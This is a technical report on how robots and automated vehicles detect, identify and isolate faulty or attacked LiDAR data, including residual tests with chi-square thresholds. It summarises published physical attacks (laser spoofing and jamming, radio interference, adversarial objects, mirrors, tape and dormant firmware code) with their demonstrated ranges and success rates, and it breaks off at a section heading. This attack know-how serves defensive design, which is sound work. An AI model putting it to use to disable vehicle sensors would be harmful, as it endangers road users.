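# Detecting, identifying and isolating faulty or attacked LiDAR data

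## What a LiDAR reports, and what detection, identification and isolation mean

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. Robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse vehicles, drones and automated cars use LiDAR sensors to find obstacles and work out their own position. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, dates the idea to 1953 and the first LiDAR-like system, built by Hughes Aircraft, to 1961. Low-cost commercial units are much more recent.

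Dirt on the cover, a failing receiver, a mirror or a person aiming a laser at the sensor can make a LiDAR report an object that isn't there or miss a real one. A vehicle that acts on such data may brake unnecessarily or hit something. Engineers therefore build mechanisms that detect bad data, identify what is wrong with it and keep the corrupted part from reaching the steering software.

### From a delay to a distance

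Most automotive LiDARs work by direct time of flight. The sensor fires a laser pulse a few nanoseconds long and times the arrival of its reflection. The light travels out and back, so the range R is half the delay τ multiplied by the speed of light c:

R = cτ / 2

An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the pulse left comes from a surface 15 metres away (300,000,000 m/s × 0.0000001 s / 2). A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

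In the common design, a comparator stops the clock. This circuit fires when the voltage from the light detector rises above a set level, which sunlight alone can occasionally cause. Guo sets the level at five times the standard deviation of the background noise, which keeps the chance of a false trigger below 3 in 10 million per comparison. The circuit makes about 400 comparisons while waiting for one echo. Guo calculates that 99.977% of triggers are correct even when the echo is so faint that the circuit detects it only half the time.

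Random noise therefore adds few false measurements. Another laser can add them more easily, because a plain comparator responds to any sufficiently bright light that gets through the sensor's colour filter. If a pulse from another laser arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the LiDAR reports a surface at 15 metres, just as it would for a true echo. An attacker can exploit this by sending light into the LiDAR to make it report false echoes or lose true ones, which is called spoofing. Some LiDARs sweep the frequency of a continuous beam instead of sending pulses, and compare the echo with the outgoing light. Guo notes that background light and interference from other devices do not affect these LiDARs. Pulsed LiDARs remain the most popular type.

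Each measured echo is called a return. It consists of a range, the direction the sensor was pointing at that moment, and often a brightness.

### One plane or many

All the returns from one sweep make up a scan. In a 2D scan they lie in a single plane, usually horizontal. *Correspondenceless scan-to-map-scan matching of homoriented 2D scans for mobile robot localisation* (Filotheou, 2021) defines such a scan as an ordered list of range and angle pairs. A return at range r and angle a has coordinates x = r cos a, y = r sin a, and converting every pair this way gives a point cloud.

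For *Semantic2D*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2024) drove a small robot through university buildings with a Hokuyo 2D sensor that covers 270 degrees in quarter-degree steps. Each scan has 1,081 returns, and at 10 metres neighbouring returns are about 4.4 centimetres apart. Xie and colleagues favour 2D sensors for mobile robots, which are cheaper and smaller than 3D sensors and need less computing. But a single 2D slice contains little information about shape, so doors, lifts and walls all appear as straight lines.

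A 2D scan also misses whatever lies above or below its plane. *Omobot* (2024), on a low-cost robot that searches for people who have fallen, reports one collision in half an hour of driving and gives the example of an office chair, where the scan detects the stem but the robot hits the wider feet. Tilted ground causes a different problem. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), two 2D sensors 0.8 metres above an orchard floor returned clouds of points that did not come from posts or trunks, because the scan plane hit the leaf canopy on convex slopes and the ground on concave ones. Most of those ranges were accurate, and a test of the sensor's hardware would have found nothing wrong. The error was in assuming that anything in the plane was a post, a trunk or a hedge.

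Safety laser scanners, which stop a machine when a person comes too near, also cannot detect objects above the plane they scan. *High-tech integration made easy* (2023), a guide from the sensor maker SICK, recommends a 3D camera partly for this reason. The fourth edition of the international standard for such protective devices (IEC, 2025) covers detection zones in two or three dimensions and devices whose smallest detectable object measures between 30 and 200 millimetres, but it does not cover outdoor use.

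A 3D scan adds the vertical angle. The sensor measures along many channels, each at a different elevation, so the result resembles a stack of 2D scans. *Development and Evaluation of a Reconfigurable 3D LiDAR Sensor for Improved Perception* (Nithul, Smaran and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 channels as typical for semi-outdoor mobile robots, 32 for aerial platforms, and 64 or 128 for outdoor automated vehicles. A 3D scan includes the height and outline that a 2D scan lacks, but it still has gaps. An object on a raised surface can lie outside the vertical field of view however close it is, and a small or distant object may produce too few returns for software to recognise it. If channels are 2 degrees apart, neighbouring channels are separated by 70 centimetres of height at a distance of 20 metres.

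In both kinds of scan, an opaque object hides what is behind it. A return therefore indicates both that something reflected light at that range and that nothing opaque was in front of it. Several of the checks against spoofing depend on the second point.

### What the vehicle does with the data

Finding obstacles can be simple. The forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) takes the points above an assumed ground plane, groups neighbouring points into objects, and triggers an emergency brake if an object overlaps the path ahead. The other use of LiDAR data is estimating pose, the position and heading of the sensor or vehicle. A robot can estimate its pose from its motion sensors alone (dead reckoning), but small errors add up and the estimate drifts. LiDAR data can correct this drift.

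*Scan matching* estimates motion or pose by finding the shift and rotation that align two scans with the least total squared distance between them. If the scans were taken at different times, this alignment gives the robot's movement between them. Filotheou instead aligns the real scan with a virtual one, computed by tracing rays from the estimated pose to the nearest surface in a map. The alignment then gives the error in the estimated pose. If no shift and rotation align the two scans, the map, the starting estimate or the LiDAR data must be wrong, so a failed match can help reveal faults.

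A *Kalman filter* keeps a running estimate of pose and corrects it with every new measurement. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, write one step of it as

new estimate = F(x̂, u) + K (y − o(x̂))

Here F predicts the next pose from the current estimate x̂ and the control command u, o(x̂) is the measurement expected at x̂, and y is the actual measurement. The term in brackets is the residual, the difference between the actual and expected measurements. The gain K sets how much of the residual is added to the estimate. It grows when the prediction is uncertain and shrinks when the sensor is noisy. Suppose the filter puts a robot 10.0 metres from a wall and the sensor gives 10.4. With a gain of 0.25, the estimate moves to 10.1. Since the filter already computes the residual, a fault test can use it with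 almost no extra computation. However, if the measurement error grows slowly enough, the correction pulls the estimate along with it and the residual stays small, which can hide the fault from the test.

A *learned object detector* is a neural network trained on scans in which people have already marked the cars, pedestrians and other objects. For a new point cloud it produces a list of three-dimensional boxes, each around something it has classed as an object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, use such boxes to sort the points above the ground into separate obstacles. The forklift's grouping method responds to any lump of points in the way, whereas a network may overlook a shape unlike those in its training data. Someone can exploit this with an adversarial object, a real object shaped so that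 the network fails to recognise it. The LiDAR then measures correctly and the vehicle still misses the obstacle. (An "object detector" in this sense finds things in the scene; a "detector" without the qualifier finds bad data.)

### Four steps, and two vocabularies

Control engineers named the steps of fault handling long before anyone attacked a LiDAR. Isermann and Ballé published the classical definitions in 1997 in the International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020) apply similar terms to car sensors in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, and *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) applies them to the whole vehicle. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on spoofing, use the same words with different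 meanings and in a different order.

| Source | Detection | Isolation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFAC | Which faults are present, and when | Kind, location and time of the fault | Size of the fault and its course over time |
| Goelles and colleagues | Whether a fault occurred | Which part of the sensor is faulty | How severe the fault is |
| *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* | Whether a fault is present | Where it is | Its type, shape and size |
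| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Vehicles' observations deviate from one another | Separating the corrupted parts of the raw data | Which vehicle the attacker has spoofed |

The classical meaning of "isolation", finding which component is faulty, suits a machine with a broken part to repair. During spoofing, every component of the LiDAR may be working correctly, so the security papers use "isolation" to mean finding which region of the scan not to trust.

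This report uses the following terms as the security papers do. *Detection* is noticing that some data are wrong. *Identification* is working out which sensor is affected and by what kind of fault or attack. *Isolation* is locating the corrupted data and excluding them so that the rest can be used. *Recovery* is restoring function afterwards, and Goelles and colleagues list wiping or heating the sensor cover, realigning the sensor and filtering the point cloud as ways to do it. In the older literature, "isolation" means roughly what "identification" means here.

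### Faults, attackers and two measures of success

Goelles and colleagues count a security attack as one of seven classes of fault. They distinguish it only by intent from crosstalk, which is accidental interference from another vehicle's sensor. IFAC's committee on fault diagnosis also now includes cyber-attacks in its scope. There is a good case for treating faults and attacks together, since the same residual may help detect a false return whether a fault or an attack caused it.

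Tests predict a detector's performance more reliably for faults than for attacks. A fault, such as mud on the cover, does not react to the detector, so the miss rate in a fair test is a reasonable forecast for similar conditions. An attacker may be adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and design the attack to get past it. Such an attacker will look for the cases the detector misses, and a miss rate of 1% is little comfort if they can produce those cases at will. Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work that designed a stealthy attack against a controller equipped with an anomaly detector.

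Researchers usually report test results as recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of corrupted items that the detector catches, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are corrupted. When corruption is rare, a detector can have high recall but low precision. For example, a LiDAR that delivers 20 scans a second delivers 72,000 an hour. If 100 of those are corrupted and a detector catches 95, its recall is 95%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the clean scans, that adds 719 false alarms, and its precision is 95 out of 814, or about 12%. Results also depend on whether the items counted are scans or returns. A detector that flags every attacked scan but removes only half the false returns in each has a recall of 100% counted by scan and 50% counted by return.

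### One false obstacle, step by step

The 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues simulates all four steps. A delivery drone flies through a city with a 2D LiDAR, two inertial navigation units that estimate its position, and a map of the buildings. The attacker adds false points to the scan around x = 5.5, y = −11.6 metres, which is about 12.8 metres away at an angle of −65 degrees. These points create a phantom, an object that appears in the data but does not exist at that place. On a real sensor, light would have to reach the receiver about 86 nanoseconds after each pulse sent in that direction. In the simulation, the attacker also shifts the reading of the first navigation unit by 20 metres at the same time.

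The software uses the map to predict what the LiDAR should report at each of the two estimated positions. It detects a problem because neither prediction matches the real scan, and identifies the sources by how each prediction differs from it. The whole prediction from the first navigation unit is out of place, which suggests that the unit's position is wrong. The prediction from the second unit matches the scan except in one narrow sector, which suggests that the LiDAR has false returns there. To isolate the faults, the software removes that sector from both the real and the predicted scan and ignores the first unit. The drone then recovers by steering with the second unit's position, which the rest of the scan confirms.

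In the simulation, the drone avoided every obstacle, while a comparison drone did not. The comparison favors the method, because the second drone relied only on the compromised navigation unit and had no checks. The identification step depends heavily on the map. A crane put up after the map was made would produce the same narrow mismatch as the phantom, so the method would remove its returns too. Zhang and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

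## Listing the faults and attacks to be covered

The simulated drone faced one kind of LiDAR attack, a cluster of false points in a narrow sector. Real LiDAR data can go wrong in many other ways. A check for false points won't detect missing ones, and a method that relies on most of the scan being correct fails when the whole scan is bad. A designer therefore has to decide early which faults and attacks the mechanism should handle. It is most useful to describe each one by its trace, the pattern it leaves in the data, because a detector has only the data to work with.

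### Ordinary faults

Goelles and colleagues sort faults into seven classes:

- *Defective subcomponent*: the transmitter, receiver or processing unit fails.
- *Damage to the cover*: a scratch, crack, hole or deformation, or a missing cover.
- *Layer on the cover*: dirt, water, ice, salt or snow.
- *Mounting issue*: the sensor has shifted or vibrates.
- *Unfavourable environment*: rain, fog, snow, hail, dust, smoke, extreme temperature, stray light or electromagnetic interference.
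- *Crosstalk*: another vehicle's sensor interferes by accident.
- *Security attack*: someone interferes on purpose.

Faults in the same class can affect the data in quite different ways. A layer on the sensor's cover may hide real objects, create false ones or cause software to misclassify objects. Because the layer moves with the sensor, the errors stay in the same directions relative to the sensor while the scene changes. Fog, rain, snow, dust and smoke all scatter the laser light, so Goelles and colleagues suggest that a single method might work for several of them. A shifted sensor is harder to notice because every range is still correct. If the sensor has turned by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 87 centimetres to one side, but no part of the scan looks odd compared with the rest.

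Researchers have given these faults very unequal attention. The survey found 95 relevant publications up to the end of 2019. Of these, 46 dealt with environmental conditions, most often rain and fog, but only two of the 46 applied an algorithm to reduce the effects. Two publications dealt with mounting and one with damage to the cover. None dealt with a sensor that had changed position, although this is not an unusual fault on a forklift or a farm robot. The counts measure researchers' interest, so a designer can't use them to judge how often each fault occurs.

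There is also little published research on defective components, because manufacturers keep the internals of their sensors secret. Patents give some idea of what the built-in diagnostics do. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical scheme in which the sensor checks itself at start-up and at intervals afterwards. It issues a warning and keeps working at reduced performance after a minor fault, but may shut down after a severe one. The vehicle's software may therefore receive a warning, data with missing returns or no data at all when a component breaks.

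One later incident does not fit the seven classes well. According to the Cadena 3 news report *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino*, automated vehicles with sensors from the Chinese manufacturer Hesai stopped working for a whole day in early 2024 because the company had not properly accounted for the leap day. The nearest class is a defective processing unit, but nothing had broken. A backup LiDAR of the same model would presumably not protect against this kind of fault, because it would run the same software and fail at the same moment.

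### From 8 degrees of false returns to 80

Surveys categorize attacks differently. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) reviews 19 physical attacks that involve spoofing, reflective objects or adversarial objects. A designer's list should also include electromagnetic interference, tape on the sensor and compromised firmware (the software inside the LiDAR).

An injection attack adds returns where there is no object. Early attack equipment could add few of them. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attack on a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor, from more than 10 metres away. The attack produced false points in all 16 of the sensor's channels, but across only 8 degrees horizontally. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) assumes an attacker who can add at most 200 points.

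A car close ahead normally produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker limited to 200 points had to exploit a weakness in the object detector to make it report a car. A defence could therefore look for objects with too few points to be real.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) removed much of that advantage in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better optics and more precise timing, they injected 6,131 points across 82 degrees of a VLP-16's scan from 10 metres away indoors, and 6,514 points across 84 degrees outdoors. They could arrange the points in the shape of a car, a person or a line of text. An attacker with this equipment can imitate a nearby car directly, so a defence that relies on phantoms being sparse may fail.

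Isolating the wider sector also discards more data. In a 2D scan that covers 270 degrees, cutting out 8 degrees discards 3% of the returns, while cutting out 80 degrees discards 30%. The remaining 70% may not be enough to find a pose or a safe path.

Sato and colleagues measured position errors in the false points of about 10 centimetres within a scan and about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. A phantom car would therefore have a rough surface and would jitter, which a real parked car does not do. These errors came from the timing of the attack equipment, so better equipment could reduce them.

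The sensor model matters even more. Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs, including six newer designs. The newer ones either randomise the timing of their pulses or use pulse fingerprinting, which gives the pulses a pattern so the sensor can recognise its own echoes. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs interfering with one another. The team measured injection on seven of the sensors and could choose the phantom's shape only on the VLP-16.

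| Sensor | Generation | Most points injected | Control over the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | First | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | First | 9,711 | No, points come in pairs at equal range |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Newer | 28 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Newer | 113 | No |
| Intel L515 | Newer | 321 | No |
| Robosense Helios | Newer | 3,203 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Newer | 19,182 | No |

The newer sensors differ widely. Timing randomisation protected the OS1-32 almost completely, but the Horizon, which also varies its timing, took in more false points than any other sensor. A listing on a data sheet is therefore not enough to judge how strong the feature is. False points appear in pairs on the VLP-32c because it fires two lasers at once and one attack pulse reaches both receivers. These pairs can help reveal an attack, since real surfaces seldom lie at exactly matching ranges in pair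 after pair.

Injected points can do harm without resembling an object. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used them to disturb scan matching, which made the vehicle's estimated pose drift.

### Missing returns and jamming

A removal attack makes the returns from a real object disappear. One form moves them below the sensor's minimum range, so the sensor discards them as unreliable. The gap this leaves is only weak evidence of an attack, because open sky, dark surfaces and glass can also leave gaps. Earlier researchers removed about 4,000 points in this way, but the method depends on predicting the sensor's pulses and fails against newer sensor designs.

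In a jamming attack, the attacker floods the LiDAR with rapid pulses, which requires no such prediction. In almost every measurement, the sensor mistakes one of these pulses for the echo. The returns from a car then scatter to random ranges, and the object detector no longer finds the car. Sato and colleagues displaced more than 5,000 points in an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

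The scatter is conspicuous, so detecting this attack should be fairly easy. Working out which objects the scatter hides is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato et al., 2026) points out that the true echo still reaches the receiver. It appears in the full waveform, the record of light intensity over time, but most sensors keep only the strongest peak and discard the rest. The attack also leaves a trace in the waveform, because receivers that measure at the same moment pick up the same pattern of attack pulses, whereas true echoes differ according to what each beam has hit. A designer who has only the finished point cloud can use neither the echo nor the pattern.

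### Tests at driving speed

Until recently, researchers had spoofed only stationary or very slow targets, leaving doubt about whether anyone could hit a small sensor on a moving car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security symposium in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested attacks on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h. They tried to hide a pedestrian from the car using roadside equipment that began tracking it from 110 metres away.

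With the car travelling at 60 km/h, jamming the Livox Horizon succeeded 100% of the time at 30 to 70 metres from the pedestrian and 96% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The rate fell to 85% below 20 metres, but a car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. Higher speed did not weaken the attack. The object detector generally missed the pedestrian only when it lost at least 95% of the pedestrian's returns, so a defence that recovers even a small share of them could help.

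Pulse fingerprinting made the attack harder. Against the Hesai AT128, which uses it, an adapted form of jamming succeeded every time beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The researchers attribute the drop to their equipment, which failed to detect the LiDAR's light during some scans. Between 20 and 30 metres, the object detector also missed the pedestrian about half the time without an attack, so the 50% success rate is weak evidence that the attack had any effect at that distance.

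Injection affected a much narrower sector at speed. The team projected a phantom wall at a Velodyne VLP-32c on the moving car. At 20 to 30 metres from the wall, the scan contained an average of 1,016 false points across about 10 degrees. At 50 to 60 metres, it contained only 248 points across 3 degrees. The 80-degree figure comes from a stationary sensor no more than 10 metres from the attacker. A designer of a slow indoor robot should plan for 80 degrees. For a car on a fast road, 10 degrees is closer to what researchers have achieved so far, although stronger equipment could widen the sector.

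A person drove the car in all the high-speed tests. The tests of automated driving used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under jamming. In another run, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a phantom wall and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

These tests are strong evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory, but they had some limits. The private road was flat and straight, the attackers knew the sensor's height, and the pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The automated vehicle carried a first-generation LiDAR, used no other kind of sensor to find obstacles, and never reached road speed.

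### Interference with the electronics

An attacker can also corrupt LiDAR data with radio waves instead of light. The waves can induce currents in the sensor's wiring, which its circuits process as signals. Jin and colleagues tested five commercial LiDARs with an antenna 30 centimetres away and found several traces of this interference.

The mildest effect, seen on four of the five sensors, was a range error of up to 10 centimetres, against a normal error of about 2 centimetres. On all five, returns vanished or moved by more than a metre. The VLP-16 and the RS-16 lost the entire point cloud, and the other three sensors lost part of it. The VLP-16 and the RS-M1 also shut down completely at certain radio frequencies, and the VLP-16 stayed off until someone restarted it. In a separate test, the researchers injected more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16's scan.

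The sensor's diagnostic readings can help identify this attack. While returns were vanishing, the VLP-16's reported temperature jumped between −200 and 150 °C, when the true value was about 40 °C. Before a shutdown, its reported rotation speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute. A simple plausibility check on these readings would raise an alarm, since a working LiDAR can't cool by 200 °C in a moment.

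The same diagnostic readings are also part of the weakness. At some radio frequencies, the interference swamped the receiver, and the points returned gradually as Jin and colleagues reduced the power. At others, the points returned all at once, which suggests that false readings had triggered the sensor's fault protection and made it discard good data. A designer who trusts the diagnostics would conclude that the LiDAR had broken down.

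The attack's practical reach is less clear. The researchers hid an object from a LiDAR 5 metres away without precise aiming, but that distance is much shorter than the 110 metres in the laser tests. Only the two older models shut down, perhaps because newer ones handle severe faults better.

### Deceptive objects, mirrors and tape

An adversarial object causes errors in the object detector's output, while the measured ranges remain correct. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an object on a car's roof that hid the whole car from the detector with a success rate of 80%. A method that groups points, like the forklift's, would still detect an obstacle there, so disagreement between the two methods could be a warning sign.

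Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, use artificial shadows instead. A LiDAR shadow is the area behind an object from which no returns come. An artificial shadow can lead an object detector to report an object that isn't there, and the team demonstrated the attack at distances of 1 to 14 metres. The attack leaves a shadow in the data with no object in front to cast it.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can add objects to LiDAR data or remove them, without any transmitter. Ordinary mirrors and windows have similar effects, so it may not be possible to tell an attack from an accidental reflection using the data alone.

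In the more recent Perspective-Shift attack, the attacker sticks a particular tape over a LiDAR or camera. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the attack, which researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec symposium in August 2026. Judging by its name, the tape may shift the sensor's view rather than just block it. If so, ranges could remain plausible while directions were wrong, much as with a shifted mounting but perhaps in only part of the scan. The attacker has to touch the sensor, which is easy with a parked car, and inspecting the sensor before each trip would be a simple defence.

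### Compromised firmware

All the attacks described so far leave the LiDAR's own software intact. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) instead put dormant malicious code into an Ouster OS1-128, in a closed test with technical support from the manufacturer. A brief external light signal activated the code at distances of up to about 90 metres and on a vehicle moving at up to about 56 km/h. The code then altered the point cloud before the sensor sent it out.

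The false people were hard to tell from real ones because they had shadows behind them and a natural density of points. Neighbouring points on one false person lay 1.3 centimetres apart at a range of 2.0 metres, while those on real pedestrians lay 2.3 centimetres apart at 3.7 metres. The ratio of spacing to range is nearly the same for both, so a density check does not expose the false person. In one recording of 8,006 scans, an object detector reported the false person in 77% of the scans.

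Hallyburton and Pajic also tested the code on an automated ground vehicle with unmodified driving software. When the LiDAR went into a fault state, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When false people appeared in its path, it tried to steer around them and eventually abandoned its mission. When the code erased a traffic barrel, the vehicle hit it. The vehicle's cameras did not prevent any of these outcomes.

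Each result comes from a single demonstration. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that checks on the sensor's output are poorly suited to this attack, because its code can shape any property a check examines. They did not test this claim by measuring how well anomaly detectors or comparisons with other sensors would perform. They recommend first verifying the code that runs inside the sensor, with output checks as a second layer.

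Nobody in these sources has found such code in a LiDAR on the market. Cadena 3 reports that the US government's Idaho National Laboratory has reviewed Chinese-made LiDARs for security risks. Some US politicians fear back doors, and the head of a competing manufacturer has warned that someone could disable many sensors at once, which the report describes as only a concern for now.

### A table for the designer

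The table lists what researchers have demonstrated. Attackers can do at least this much and may be able to do more. The spoofed sector grew tenfold between 2019 and 2023.

| Fault or attack | Trace in the data | Extent affected | Demonstrated conditions | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed component or software | Warnings, missing returns or no data | Part or all of the scan | Ordinary use; a date error stopped vehicles for a day | The sensor works as specified |
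| Dirt or damage on the cover | Missing or false objects in directions that stay fixed | Directions behind the affected patch | Ordinary use; little work on damage | The cover lets light through unchanged |
| Shifted mounting | Correct ranges in the wrong places | Whole scan | Ordinary use; almost unstudied by 2019 | The sensor's position on the vehicle is known |
| Rain, fog, snow, dust | Scattered false returns and lost distant ones | Up to the whole scan | Ordinary use; the best-studied class | The air is clear |
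| Crosstalk | Stray false returns | Varies with the other sensor | Other LiDARs nearby | Only the sensor's own light reaches the receiver |
| Injection, older sensors | Phantom that may jitter between scans, or points in pairs | About 80° when stationary, 10° at 60 km/h | Up to 10 m when stationary; 20–30 m from the phantom at speed | Every echo comes from the sensor's own pulse |
| Injection, newer sensors | False points without a chosen shape | 28 to 19,182 points | Stationary tests on five models | Random timing or fingerprinting stops all false returns |
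| Removal by moving returns too close | A gap | About 4,000 points | Older sensors only | No return means no object |
| Jamming | Random ranges; identical pulses in simultaneous receivers | Over 5,000 points, enough to hide five cars | Car at 60 km/h, tracked from 110 m | The strongest echo is the true one |
| Electromagnetic interference | Range errors, missing or false points, absurd diagnostics, shutdown | Part or all of the scan | Five models at 30 cm; object hidden at 5 m | Internal readings are reliable |
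| Adversarial object | Correct ranges, but no object reported | One object | Object on a car roof, 80% success | Correct ranges lead to correct object detection |
| Artificial shadow | A shadow with nothing to cast it | One patch of the scene | 1 to 14 m | A shadow implies an object |
| Mirror | Objects added or missing | Directions that meet the mirror | No transmitter needed | Light returns straight from the first surface |
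| Tape on the sensor | Probably shifted directions | Directions behind the tape | Attacker must touch the sensor | The sensor's view is unaltered |
| Compromised firmware | Realistic phantoms, erased objects or a fault state | Any part of the scan | One model in a closed test; one vehicle run per effect | The sensor reports what it measured |

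## Setting up a residual test and choosing its threshold

A residual test raises an alarm when the difference between the predicted and actual measurements is too large to be ordinary noise. Choosing the threshold for that difference is the difficult part.

### From a prediction to a score

The test needs two models:

x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_{k−1}) + w

z_k = h(x_k) + v

Here x_k is the pose at time step k, u is the control command, and f is the motion model. The measurement is z_k, and h gives the measurement expected at a pose. The random errors w and v have mean zero and covariances Q and R. A covariance is a matrix that contains the variance (the squared standard deviation) of each error and describes how the errors vary together. For a single value, it is just the variance.

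Each new measurement goes through five steps:

1. Predict the pose from the last estimate: x̂ = f(x̂_{k−1}, u_{k−1}). The covariance of this prediction is P = A P_{k−1} Aᵀ + Q, where P_{k−1} is the covariance of the last estimate and the matrix A holds the derivatives of f. The superscript T means a transposed matrix.
2. Subtract the predicted measurement from the real one to get the residual: r = z_k − h(x̂).
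3. Work out how much the residual should vary: S = C P Cᵀ + R, where C holds the derivatives of h.
4. Weight the residual by that covariance to get a score: q = rᵀ S⁻¹ r.
5. Raise an alarm if q exceeds a threshold T.

A Kalman filter needs S anyway, because its inverse appears in the formula for the gain that Zhang and colleagues use.

For a single value, the score is r²/S. The robot in the earlier example predicted a wall at 10.0 metres and measured 10.4. If the prediction has a variance of 0.01 m² and the sensor 0.03 m², then S is 0.04 m² and the score is 0.4² / 0.04 = 4, which means the residual is two standard deviations from zero.

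If the errors are Gaussian and the models are accurate, the score of a healthy sensor follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of values in the measurement. For a false alarm in 1% of tests, the designer sets T at 6.635 for one value, 9.210 for two and 15.086 for five. The robot's score of 4 is below all three thresholds, so it would pass.

Testing values together can give a different result from testing them separately. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, give an example with the two wheels of a small robot. Each wheel has a score of 5, so each passes its own test, which has a limit of 6.635. If the wheels' errors are uncorrelated, their joint score is 10, which exceeds the joint limit of 9.210. Two moderately high scores are unlikely to occur together by chance. The same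 arithmetic applies to two LiDAR distances.

A joint test can also miss a fault that an individual test would catch. Scores of 8 and 0.5 add up to 8.5, which passes the joint test, although the score of 8 fails its own test. With five values, an error in one of them has to reach 3.9 standard deviations to cross the joint limit, compared with 2.6 in its own test. This problem becomes severe when the test covers the hundreds of returns in a whole scan.

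### Finding the bad sensor among three

Guo and colleagues tested the method on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in a 3 by 4 metre room. The robot had a 2D LiDAR with a 240-degree view, wheel encoders that measured how far each wheel had turned, and an indoor positioning system based on motion-capture cameras.

The software did not test individual LiDAR returns. It fitted straight lines to the scan, matched them to the four known walls, and calculated the robot's heading and its perpendicular distance from each wall. For a LiDAR at the robot's centre, the expected distance to wall j is

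d_j = D_j − x cos φ_j − y sin φ_j

where (x, y) is the robot's position, D_j is the distance of the wall from the map's origin, and φ_j is the direction of the wall from there. If a wall lies 1.5 metres from the origin in the x direction and the robot is at x = 0.2, the LiDAR should measure 1.3 metres. This reduces the scan to at most five numbers. A phantom that does not disturb the fitted lines would leave all five unchanged, so the test would miss it.

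A large residual shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. The software therefore tests several hypotheses in parallel, each treating some sensors as clean and the rest as suspect. With three sensors, seven combinations have at least one clean sensor. Guo and colleagues use only the three combinations with a single clean sensor, which they say detect attacks equally well with less computing.

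Under each hypothesis, the software compares the reading of the sensor assumed clean with the motion predicted from the wheel commands. It attributes the difference to a possible wheel fault, corrects the prediction and updates the pose. It then estimates each suspect sensor's error by subtracting the reading expected at that pose from the actual reading.

To choose between the hypotheses, the software calculates a likelihood for each:

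N = exp(−νᵀ V⁻¹ ν / 2) / ((2π)^{n/2} |V|^{1/2})

Here ν is the residual that remains for the supposedly clean sensor after the wheel correction, V is its covariance, |V| is the determinant of V, and n is the number of independent values in ν. The software multiplies each hypothesis's N by its previous weight and picks the hypothesis with the highest result. It keeps every weight at or above a small minimum, so a hypothesis can recover if the attack moves to another sensor.

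Suppose someone cuts the LiDAR's cable and every distance reads zero. If the software treats the LiDAR as clean, the likelihood is low because no wheel fault explains the readings well. If it treats the positioning system as clean, the prediction fits. The LiDAR then fails its chi-square test and the wheel encoder passes.

The team ran 11 attack scenarios and nine runs without an attack. The software detected every attack and identified its target, even when two of the three sensors were bad. It took 0.23 seconds to detect the disconnected LiDAR and 0.55 seconds to detect an obstruction that falsified only the distance to the left wall. The average detection delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for attacks on the wheels. Across all the tests, the false-positive rate was 0.86% and the false-negative rate was 0.97%, both counted by time step.

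These rates are probably optimistic, because Guo and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same 20 runs. The robot also moved at only about 5 centimetres a second, and none of the attacks was designed to get past the test. The researchers calculated that an attacker could shift the positioning data by less than 2 centimetres without being detected, and argued that this would do little harm. That may be true in this room, but an attacker could make larger undetected shifts on a robot with noisier sensors.

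The same group developed the method further in *RoboADS* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018), testing it on two types of robot and extending it to cover hardware and software failures as well as attacks. The abstract reports effective detection and small delays but gives no figures. A technical supplement, *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018), gives the equations for the second robot, a radio-controlled car with a LiDAR, an indoor positioning system and an inertial sensor. The car steers its front wheels, so it needs a different motion model, but the test is the same.

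### False alarms per hour

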